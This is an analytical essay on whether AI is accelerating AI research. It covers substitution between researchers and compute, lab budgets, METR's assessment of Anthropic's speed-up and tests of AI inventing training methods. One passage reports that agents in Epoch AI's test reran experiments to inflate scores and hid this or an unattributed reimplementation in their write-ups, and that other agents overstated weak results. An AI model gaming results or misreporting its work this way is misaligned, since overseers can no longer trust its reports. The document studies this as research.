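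Whitfill and Wu were mainly interested in whether software could improve explosively on a fixed number of chips. In their model, algorithms of quality A improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × R^λ. Here R is the combined research input, λ is the parallelisation penalty, and φ measures how far existing progress helps or hinders further progress. The condition for an explosion depends on σ:

- if σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1;
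- if σ is 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research;
- if σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1.

For example, with φ at 0.5, λ at 0.6 and γ at two thirds, these sums are 1.1, 0.7 and 0.5, so only the first case leads to an explosion. Whitfill and Wu think a φ above 1 is implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI. Their conditions leave out Davidson's point that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

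### Why one change reverses the answer

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed research budget of $200 million a year and pays each researcher $500,000. Over a few years the price of compute halves, frontier training runs grow tenfold, and the laboratory moves a quarter of its budget from staff to compute.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on researchers | $100 million | $50 million | Half |
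| Spending on research compute | $100 million | $150 million | 1.5 times |
| Researchers | 200 | 100 | Half |
| Price of a unit of compute | $1 | $0.50 | Half |
| Compute per researcher | 0.5 million units | 3 million units | 6 times |
| Compute in a frontier run | 10 million units | 100 million units | 10 times |
| Price of a frontier-sized experiment | $10 million | $50 million | 5 times |
| Frontier-sized experiments per researcher | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.6 times |

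Relative to researchers, a unit of compute became half as expensive, and the laboratory now uses six times as many units per researcher. Since 2^2.58 is about 6, σ is 2.58, the same as the baseline estimate. If we count frontier-sized experiments instead, an experiment became five times as expensive relative to researchers, and the number per researcher fell to 0.6 of what it was, which gives a σ of 0.32. If the laboratory had shifted its budget further, so that compute per researcher grew tenfold, as frontier runs did, the number of experiments per researcher would not have fallen, and σ would be 0.

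Both economists agree that compute's share of the budget rose from 50% to 75%, but they disagree about whether compute became cheaper or more expensive. If it became cheaper, the larger share suggests that compute can replace other inputs, whereas if it became more expensive, the larger share suggests that the laboratory can't do without it.

Whitfill and Wu allow that small experiments can be useful too. If researchers can learn what they need from runs at a thousandth of frontier scale, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many, but this changes only the constant in the equation. Using small runs affects σ only if researchers get better or worse at learning from them over time.

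The truth could easily lie between the two versions. If the size of a useful experiment grows with the square root of the frontier, about 3.2-fold in the example, each experiment costs 1.6 times as much, but the laboratory runs 1.9 times as many per researcher. No value of σ fits this, because a company minimising its costs does not switch towards the input that has become relatively more expensive. Something other than prices must have changed. For example, research methods may now need more experiments for each idea. A single σ estimated from prices may therefore misdescribe what happened in these laboratories.

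### How much the guesses matter

Whitfill and Wu see merit in both versions. The baseline has better data. But adding training compute to the equation moved the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct.

This test is weaker than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute. The same guessed number appears on both sides of the equation, so errors in it would push the estimate down even if the baseline were correct. Cancelling the duplicate leaves a comparison of headcount with wages and training compute. The estimate of −0.10 then means that, at a given level of training compute, a company whose wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute employed about 0.1% more people. That could reflect a hiring boom in which pay and staff numbers rose together. Whitfill and Wu also warn that the second estimate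 could be badly wrong, because their assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

Later evidence also contradicts Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute costs one third as much as training compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024, but Epoch AI points out that nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared companies' total R&D compute spending with the cost of training the models they released. Final training runs took 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies, compared with roughly 10% at OpenAI. At OpenAI, everything else therefore cost about nine times as much as the final runs, rather than one third as much. The gap in actual computation is probably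 smaller, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

Whitfill and Wu answer part of this by noting that an error of the same proportion in every year changes only the constant, so they could greatly understate research compute throughout without affecting σ. But the estimates will be wrong if the proportion changes over time, and it evidently can. Epoch AI finds that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though Epoch projected that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

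The baseline also leaves out better algorithms, which have made useful compute cheaper faster than chip rental prices indicate. If the price ratio w/r rises by 35% a year and σ is 2.58, compute per researcher grows 2.2-fold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the effective price ratio rises about fourfold and effective compute per researcher rises 6.5-fold. This lowers σ to 1.3, which is closer to 1 but not below it.

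The small sample makes all of this harder to sort out. Most of the variation comes from companies growing during the decade when chips got cheaper, so any other steady change in those years could be mistaken for an effect of prices. Causes can also run the other way, since a discovery that makes researchers more productive may raise both their pay and the compute they use. To deal with this, Whitfill and Wu predicted each company's wages from general wage levels where it is based, which a single laboratory hardly influences. The results barely changed, but in the second version the prediction falls just short of the usual standard of reliability for this method.

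### What laboratories spend on people and on chips

Ho and Whitfill estimated compute's weight in research from reports that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Compute is 59% of that total. Its share rose to about 75% when they counted only research staff, added pay in stock and used a broader measure of R&D. They averaged the two percentages, which gave compute a weight of two thirds. Epoch AI has since collected figures for three more companies.

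| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024, research compute only | $1 billion | $700 million | 59% |
| OpenAI, 2024, all R&D compute | $5 billion | $700 million | 88% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Up to $2.9 billion | At least 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |

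The figures for the Chinese companies are the most reliable, because both had to publish detailed accounts before selling stock in January 2026. Anthropic's figures come from press reports, and its staff figure also includes all its other costs. OpenAI's salary figure leaves out pay in stock, so the 88% share for compute is too high.

OpenAI's R&D spending then rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot, and $10.59 billion of the 2025 total went to Microsoft, its main supplier of cloud computing. For 2026, by Epoch AI's count, the company committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes, roughly three times the 2025 amount. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Much of this compute will serve customers.

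A budget share shows how much a little more compute would help now, but estimating σ requires knowing how that share responds to prices. Comparing countries could in principle help, because export controls and lower salaries probably make chips more expensive relative to researchers in China than in the United States. Chinese laboratories should therefore spend a larger share on compute than American ones if σ is below 1, and a smaller share if it is above 1. The table isn't precise enough to show which is true, because the American figures range from 59% to 88% depending on what one counts.

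All of these inferences also assume that a company's last dollar brings the same benefit whether it goes to staff or to chips. That is doubtful for companies growing this fast. They can absorb only so many new employees a year, and shares granted as pay may later be worth many times what the company expected. Some of their compute comes from cloud companies that are also their investors, at prices that may differ from market rates. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that Nvidia's dominance keeps the chip market from being fully competitive, but note that estimates based on buying chips and on renting them give fairly similar prices.

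Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, add that even an imperfect budget shows what a company believes each input is worth. This is a reasonable defence of using budget shares to measure how much compute matters today. It is a weaker defence of using them to estimate σ, because a company may be slow to change its staff when prices move, and the data would then understate how easily it could replace one input with the other.

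### From human researchers to AI researchers

Even a perfect estimate for 2014 to 2024 would describe only human labour. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025. This assumption is most doubtful for 2024, but leaving that year out makes little difference to their estimate. They also treat all labour as alike, a weakness Davidson also found in the manufacturing estimates, but AI researchers may think faster or choose experiments better than human ones.

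Automation would also remove most of the variation in relative prices that the method relies on. An automated researcher's wage is the cost of the compute that runs it. When chips get cheaper, AI labour and experiments get cheaper together, so w/r stays the same unless models need less compute to do a day's work. Economists studying an automated laboratory's past spending would have to rely on price changes that come from better models, which also change the quality of the research.

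Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows the right formula for combining people, AI systems and experiments. They would prefer to measure directly how much research effort increases when a model becomes more capable. Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of his model, so his elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks is not an estimate of σ.

### Experiments that could settle it

A laboratory could avoid most of these difficulties by setting the inputs itself. It would randomly assign research teams twice the staff, twice the compute, both or neither, and then compare their progress. If the gain from doubling staff multiplied by the gain from doubling compute equals the gain from doubling both, σ is 1. If the product is smaller than the joint gain, the inputs are complements, and if it is larger, they are substitutes. For example, if twice the staff gives 1.2 times the progress,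 twice the compute 1.5 times and both together 2 times, the product is 1.8, so the inputs are complements.

Whitfill and Wu said in August 2025 that they planned to run randomised trials. Ho and Whitfill similarly proposed giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much innovation each achieves. But a trial on small models would not show whether researchers need larger experiments as frontier models grow, which is where the two estimates differ. Ho and Whitfill therefore also proposed testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They noted that a test at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

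By September 2026 the trial was still only a proposal. Cunningham and colleagues called the 2025 findings inconclusive and listed randomised amounts of labour and compute among the data they would like laboratories to produce. They conceded that this is expensive and suggested a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of human labour. A laboratory can add or remove AI agents far more easily than people, and the result would also be more relevant to an automated laboratory. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. The same multiplication works on their answers, though managers who have never had such a choice may not know.

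The closest published work is a METR (2026) study comparing what a company gets from spending the same amount on AI agents or on people. Agents currently do better on small budgets and people on large ones, and METR calls the budget at which they perform equally well the agents' expenditure horizon. Once agents outperform people at every budget, there is no horizon, and researchers can measure the returns to AI labour directly, in dollars for each 1% gain in efficiency. The study compares two kinds of labour, so it doesn't measure how far either can replace experiments.

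According to Cunningham and colleagues, there are no public data on how much of a laboratory's R&D spending goes on running AI researchers. Laboratories could publish this important figure without running a trial. OpenAI reported that coding agents' share of its research compute had risen 100-fold, but it did not give the share itself.

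## Anthropic in 2026: faster research, and how much of it more compute explains

A laboratory's budget doesn't show how much its AI researchers contribute. The best evidence on that comes from Anthropic, which let staff of the evaluator METR study its internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on November 5. It tests premise 2, that a company can copy AI labour at will, but Anthropic's stock of chips and its use of AI grew together, so their effects are hard to separate.

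### What METR measured

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, says the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team did not try out the unreleased models and, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), did not ask to.

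The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025, and the result depends a good deal on the method.

| Method | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
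| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

A pace of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. This estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate can range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

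The lower figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their AECI scores indicated, which would mean the company improved less than it seemed to. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison unfair to its recent models. The overall judgement of about 2 also draws on non-public evidence.

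METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

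All of this is hard to check from outside. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that split.

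Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's. According to Brinsa, its public August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

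### Other explanations for the faster trend

Much of the visible jump came with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in spring 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggests that Anthropic may have used more training compute than its earlier trend implied, since leaks described a new tier of models larger than its Opus models. If so, progress should have slowed again afterwards.

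The newer models count against the single-step explanation. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone fit it but the unreleased ones do not, and that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A mixture of the two explanations is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

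The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more awkward alternative in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Anthropic's scores showed no such change that year, but their rise sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic may simply have adopted reinforcement learning of this kind on a large scale a year after OpenAI did.

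This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgement about October 2026, but most of the evidence for that judgement is secret. A new training method would raise the slope once, whereas AI that speeds up research more with each generation should keep raising it. One year of noisy scores is too little data to distinguish a steeper straight line from a curve.

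Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, disputes the larger conclusion that people draw from such trends, that AI's work on its own development will soon set off a runaway acceleration. He makes this case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published less than six weeks before METR's assessment. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's view as that an explosion is not imminent. Naam also questioned the scale of the scores. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* mentions his attempt to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public version of the index, a sensible precaution if Anthropic's models do better on the company's internal benchmarks than in Epoch AI's tests.

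METR's assessment is compatible with Naam's view, because a laboratory can double its pace and stay there without setting off an explosion. But a sustained doubling would still be a large change, and the question of which input produced it would remain open.

### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she uses the doubled pace to infer AI's uplift, the factor by which it multiplies what researchers get done. She concludes that the uplift must be far more than twofold, because researchers' labour is only one input to software progress, which is only one part of overall progress.

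Overall progress here means growth in effective compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose software used to provide half of overall progress. To double the total, it must now provide its old half plus an amount equal to the whole of the old progress, three times as much as before. In general, if software's old share was s, it must speed up by a factor of

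1 + 1/s.

This gives 3 when s is one half and 2.5 when s is two thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate of about 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Next, she assumes that labour L and experiment compute K count equally, so the speed of software progress is proportional to L^0.5 × K^0.5. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour must rise by the square of the required speed-up. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

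That uplift is enough only at the start, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the laboratory needs more and more effort to hold the new pace. Suppose research effort previously had to double every year to keep software improving at a steady pace. At twice that pace, it has to quadruple every year. Compared with the old path, the laboratory needs twice the effort at first, 2.8 times after six months and 4 times after a year. If labour supplies all of the extra effort, the laboratory needs 4, 8 and then 16 times the labour. Cotra estimates about tenfold for late 2026, but calls this very uncertain.

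She uses "tenfold" to mean that each researcher does everything ten times as fast. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less than this, because of the parallelisation penalty.

The calculation squares the speed-up, so it also magnifies any error in METR's estimate. The table repeats the calculation for other values in METR's range, assuming that software provided half to two thirds of earlier progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

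| Overall pace | Speed-up in software progress | Labour needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.9 | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 times |
| 2.9 | 3.9 to 4.8 | 15 to 23 times |

At 1.4, the figure that includes all developers, researchers would need only about three times their old output to explain the scores. At the top of the range, they would need a larger increase than most people at Anthropic would claim. The scores alone therefore can't show that AI has made researchers ten times as productive. That estimate also needs direct evidence about their work.

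### What staff report

Anthropic's staff do report something like it. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average in October was about 12 times. Cotra thinks this fits her estimate surprisingly well. According to Brinsa, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR has good reason to be careful. Kwa (2026) recalls one of its 2025 trials, in which open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Anthropic's staff have far more practice with better tools, but surveys of them have had problems too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged the company's staff survey to be little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted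 a missing answer as a negative one.

People's speed can also increase more than the value of their work. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median 3-fold change in their speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold change in the value of their work. If the same ratio held for the Slack polls, a 12-fold gain in speed would mean about a 6- to 8-fold gain in value. That is still within Cotra's range for the start of the acceleration, though applying the ratio to gains this large is speculative.

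Estimates that don't rely on people's impressions are lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the uplift this figure implies using the formula with equal weights. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

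Kwa finds that this result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers move their time to other tasks, so coding must have become enormously faster to produce eight times as much code. If code replaces other work well, they spend more time coding, so a smaller gain per hour is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out at an eightfold increase.

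The value of the code matters more. AI tends to write more lines for the same purpose, and people use it to build tools they would not have written by hand. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code, a rough figure from METR's 2025 trial, the increase after correcting for length is 4.4-fold. Kwa also considers that AI may speed up routine code more than important code, and with both corrections the uplift falls to about 2. His central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Including AI help with other work and the models released after June would raise it.

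Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted a number even smaller than 12. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained what that would mean. The company would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without them. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely.

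A trial is more informative than polls or lines of code. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used a randomly assigned AI model to try to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial compared two models, so it doesn't give the total uplift over working without AI. But if the ratio held across Anthropic's research, a 12-fold uplift would require either that Opus 4.6 had already made people nearly seven times as productive or that the best internal model was well ahead of Fable 5.

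### Tadepalli's case for compute

A much smaller uplift would be enough if experiment compute had also grown faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (November 28, 2026), Tadepalli argues that experiment compute, which he calls R&D compute, must have grown faster.

He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

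L^0.55 × K^0.45.

Suppose AI makes researchers u times as productive. They now have more ideas ready to test, so each unit of experiment compute is worth more than before. If extra compute costs the same as ever, the laboratory should buy more until it again has the old amount of compute for each unit of labour. Experiment compute then also rises by a factor of u, and software progress speeds up by

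u^0.55 × u^0.45 = u.

With u at 2.5, for example, AI's direct effect is a factor of 1.66 and the extra compute contributes a factor of 1.51, which multiply to 2.5. Going by the exponents, AI's direct effect accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI system's summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. AI's direct effect then accounts for 44% of the acceleration, compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

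Under these assumptions, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 2 to 3 times the labour, instead of Cotra's 4 to 9 times. That agrees much better with Kwa's estimate than with the Slack polls. The size of the uplift is therefore closely connected to how much of the faster progress compute explains, and anyone who believes the 12-fold figure has less need for extra compute to explain METR's result.

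### The rising cost of extra compute

The calculation assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the one before, which Tadepalli concedes is probably false. Anthropic must get the extra compute by buying more chips or by taking chips away from training and serving customers. As it takes more chips, it gives up increasingly valuable uses of them, so it should stop adding compute sooner than the calculation implies.

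Suppose that the cost of the last unit is multiplied by m each time experiment compute doubles, and write e for the base-2 logarithm of m. The laboratory then expands experiment compute by u^(0.55/(0.55 + e)) instead of u, and AI's share of the combined effect becomes

(0.55 + e)/(1 + e).

| Cost of extra compute, each time the amount doubles | AI's share of the effect of AI and compute together | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
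|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55% | 44% |
| Rises by 15% | 63% | 50% |
| Rises by half | 72% | 57% |
| Doubles | 78% | 62% |
| Rises 2.5-fold | 81% | 64% |

The last column multiplies by METR's 80%, as Tadepalli does for his main result. Barlark reports Tadepalli's reply to the objection about rising costs, which is that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. The table confirms this for the middle column. But his claim that AI's share is below half is much more sensitive to rising costs, because an increase of only 15% per doubling brings the share back up to half.

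He gives two further arguments that compute explains a large share of the speedup. First, if labour and compute are complements, more productive researchers give a laboratory an even stronger reason to buy compute, and AI's share of the combined effect stays below 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling. Second, AI's share could reach 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Such a slow response is unlikely, because how to divide compute is one of the most important decisions a laboratory makes.

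The exponents are uncertain too, but laboratories generally spend more on R&D compute than on staff, which suggests that compute should have the larger exponent. With Ho and Whitfill's exponents, two thirds for compute and one third for labour, AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 27% at constant cost. Changing the exponents alone would reproduce METR's figure only if labour's were far larger than compute's.

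Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. The extra experiments were worth running only because AI made them quick to set up, so METR may have counted their effect as AI's. Tadepalli considers this possible, according to Barlark. If so, both accounts could be right about the facts. Anthropic would have had little reason to expand experiments beyond the old trend without AI, but if it hadn't expanded them, AI would have made software progress 1.66 times as fast in the example above, instead of 2.5 times.

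The choice matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. According to Cotra, meeting it requires (1) progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and (2) an acceleration that plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. If the extra experiments count as growth in compute, the second condition becomes harder to meet. Tadepalli sees his result as support for rules that limit R&D compute.

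### How much compute Anthropic added

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's actual spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

Rapid growth in compute isn't enough to explain an acceleration, though, because compute was already growing rapidly before October 2025. Suppose Anthropic's experiment compute was on course to quadruple over the following year. In the example with u at 2.5, compute would have had to grow tenfold instead. An increase that large should be easy to see in the company's records.

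Total spending doesn't show how fast experiment compute grew, because it also covers training and the chips that serve customers. Experiment compute could have grown faster than the total if Anthropic moved chips into research, or more slowly if serving customers took a growing share. The check that Anthropic dropped would not have shown this directly either, since it concerned the split between capabilities and safety.

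Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly fills the gap. The company proposes that the public follow how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates compute. It gives a snapshot of each measure from inside the company and plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. Deciding between METR and Tadepalli, however, requires the amount of experiment compute both before October 2025 and a year later, because a single snapshot of compute allocation can't show how fast any part of it grew.

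It would also help to know how much compute Anthropic uses to run its AI agents, because some of the speedup that Tadepalli still attributes to AI is due to that compute. If Anthropic had the same models but far fewer chips to run its agents, its researchers would get less help from them.

### What held Anthropic back before and after

The interviews give some idea of how the bottleneck moved. Brinsa reports one researcher's recollection that coding a single idea could take a day or two, so people left some experiments undone, whereas with AI they now try far more. Barlark quotes another as saying that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute. For these researchers, the scarce input before late 2025 was the labour of turning ideas into working experiments. AI has made that labour plentiful, so chips to run the experiments have become more valuable.

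This is testimony from a few people, and the calculations can't confirm it. Both Cotra and Tadepalli use formulas in which σ is 1, so extra labour can't change how much compute matters. Compute can become more binding only if σ is below 1. The researchers' remarks suggest that it is, but they don't measure it.

METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but compute could still be the input that limits progress, because an input can limit a company that is able to buy more of it. Barlark reports that METR saw no significant shortage of experiment compute ahead, and Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can expand. A lab that couldn't expand would get much less out of equally good AI researchers.

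The case supports premise 2 only in part. AI labour at Anthropic is plentiful enough to matter, and faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff saw early signs that this could change soon. So far, AI mostly makes Anthropic's existing researchers faster, and a company that wants more of this labour still needs people to direct it. One researcher considered hiring the biggest cause of the speed-up, which also suggests that people are still needed. Researchers named ideas as a bottleneck alongside compute. People still choose most of the ideas, and more chips would remove this bottleneck only if AI can come up with good ideas itself.

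## Can AI supply the ideas? Epoch AI's test and the new proofs

Compute can decide who leads only if AI systems supply good ideas as well as code. The researchers Epoch AI interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than idea generation. Tests in 2026 support this view for AI research. But in theoretical computer science, AI has found proofs that people had failed to find for decades.

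### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people have recently published and the model has never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, comparing the models' inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from January 2026. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model a single score for each attempt. With SDPO, the same model also reviews its attempt using feedback, such as an error message, so it can tell which steps went wrong. Training then pushes the model to answer without the feedback as it would have answered with it, which is a form of distillation where the "stronger" model is the same model with more information.

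Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, about 16 days on a machine with eight GPUs. Without internet access, the agents had to think of a method, implement it, test it and revise it until it beat a strong existing baseline or they gave up.

Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times and counted only what the method itself contributed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

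Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look useful. If a method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, for example, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. In the transcripts, both models acknowledged that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, so adding AI researchers of this kind would also require more human reviewers.

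Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, since they showed signs of remembering its details. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its write-up didn't mention. Fable 5.1 started implementing SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Both fell short of the original, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. This bears on premise 4, that anyone with enough compute can rediscover or copy others' ideas, because on this budget the agents could not rediscover the method and had trouble copying it.

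The test covers only one method, though, and it compares AI with people who had already succeeded. Most human teams that tried to invent a training method with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fall short of SDPO too, so the result doesn't mean AI is 15% as inventive as a typical researcher. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Answering an open research question

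In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, a task with no score to improve. They asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. This avoids ordinary peer review, which is erratic. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

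The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. For each, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full web access. It did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on either question. The original authors rejected both results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents struggled more with carrying out research than with coming up with ideas. The authors gave the agents' two papers 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, at least as high as their marks for quality, clarity or significance. The agents also proposed research directions close to the authors' own. But the agents tested them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.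 AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.

In these two projects, the agents needed better judgement about when a question is answered and when an approach has failed. Compute was not the limiting input, because both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the answers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all of the same failures. AI companies have released stronger models since, but nobody has yet published results from the same test on them.

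### Proofs that AI found

The results in theoretical computer science are much more impressive. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refutes two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. Computer scientists had assumed that no algorithm could do substantially better than n² steps on 3SUM or n³ on shortest paths, but the new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams says that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

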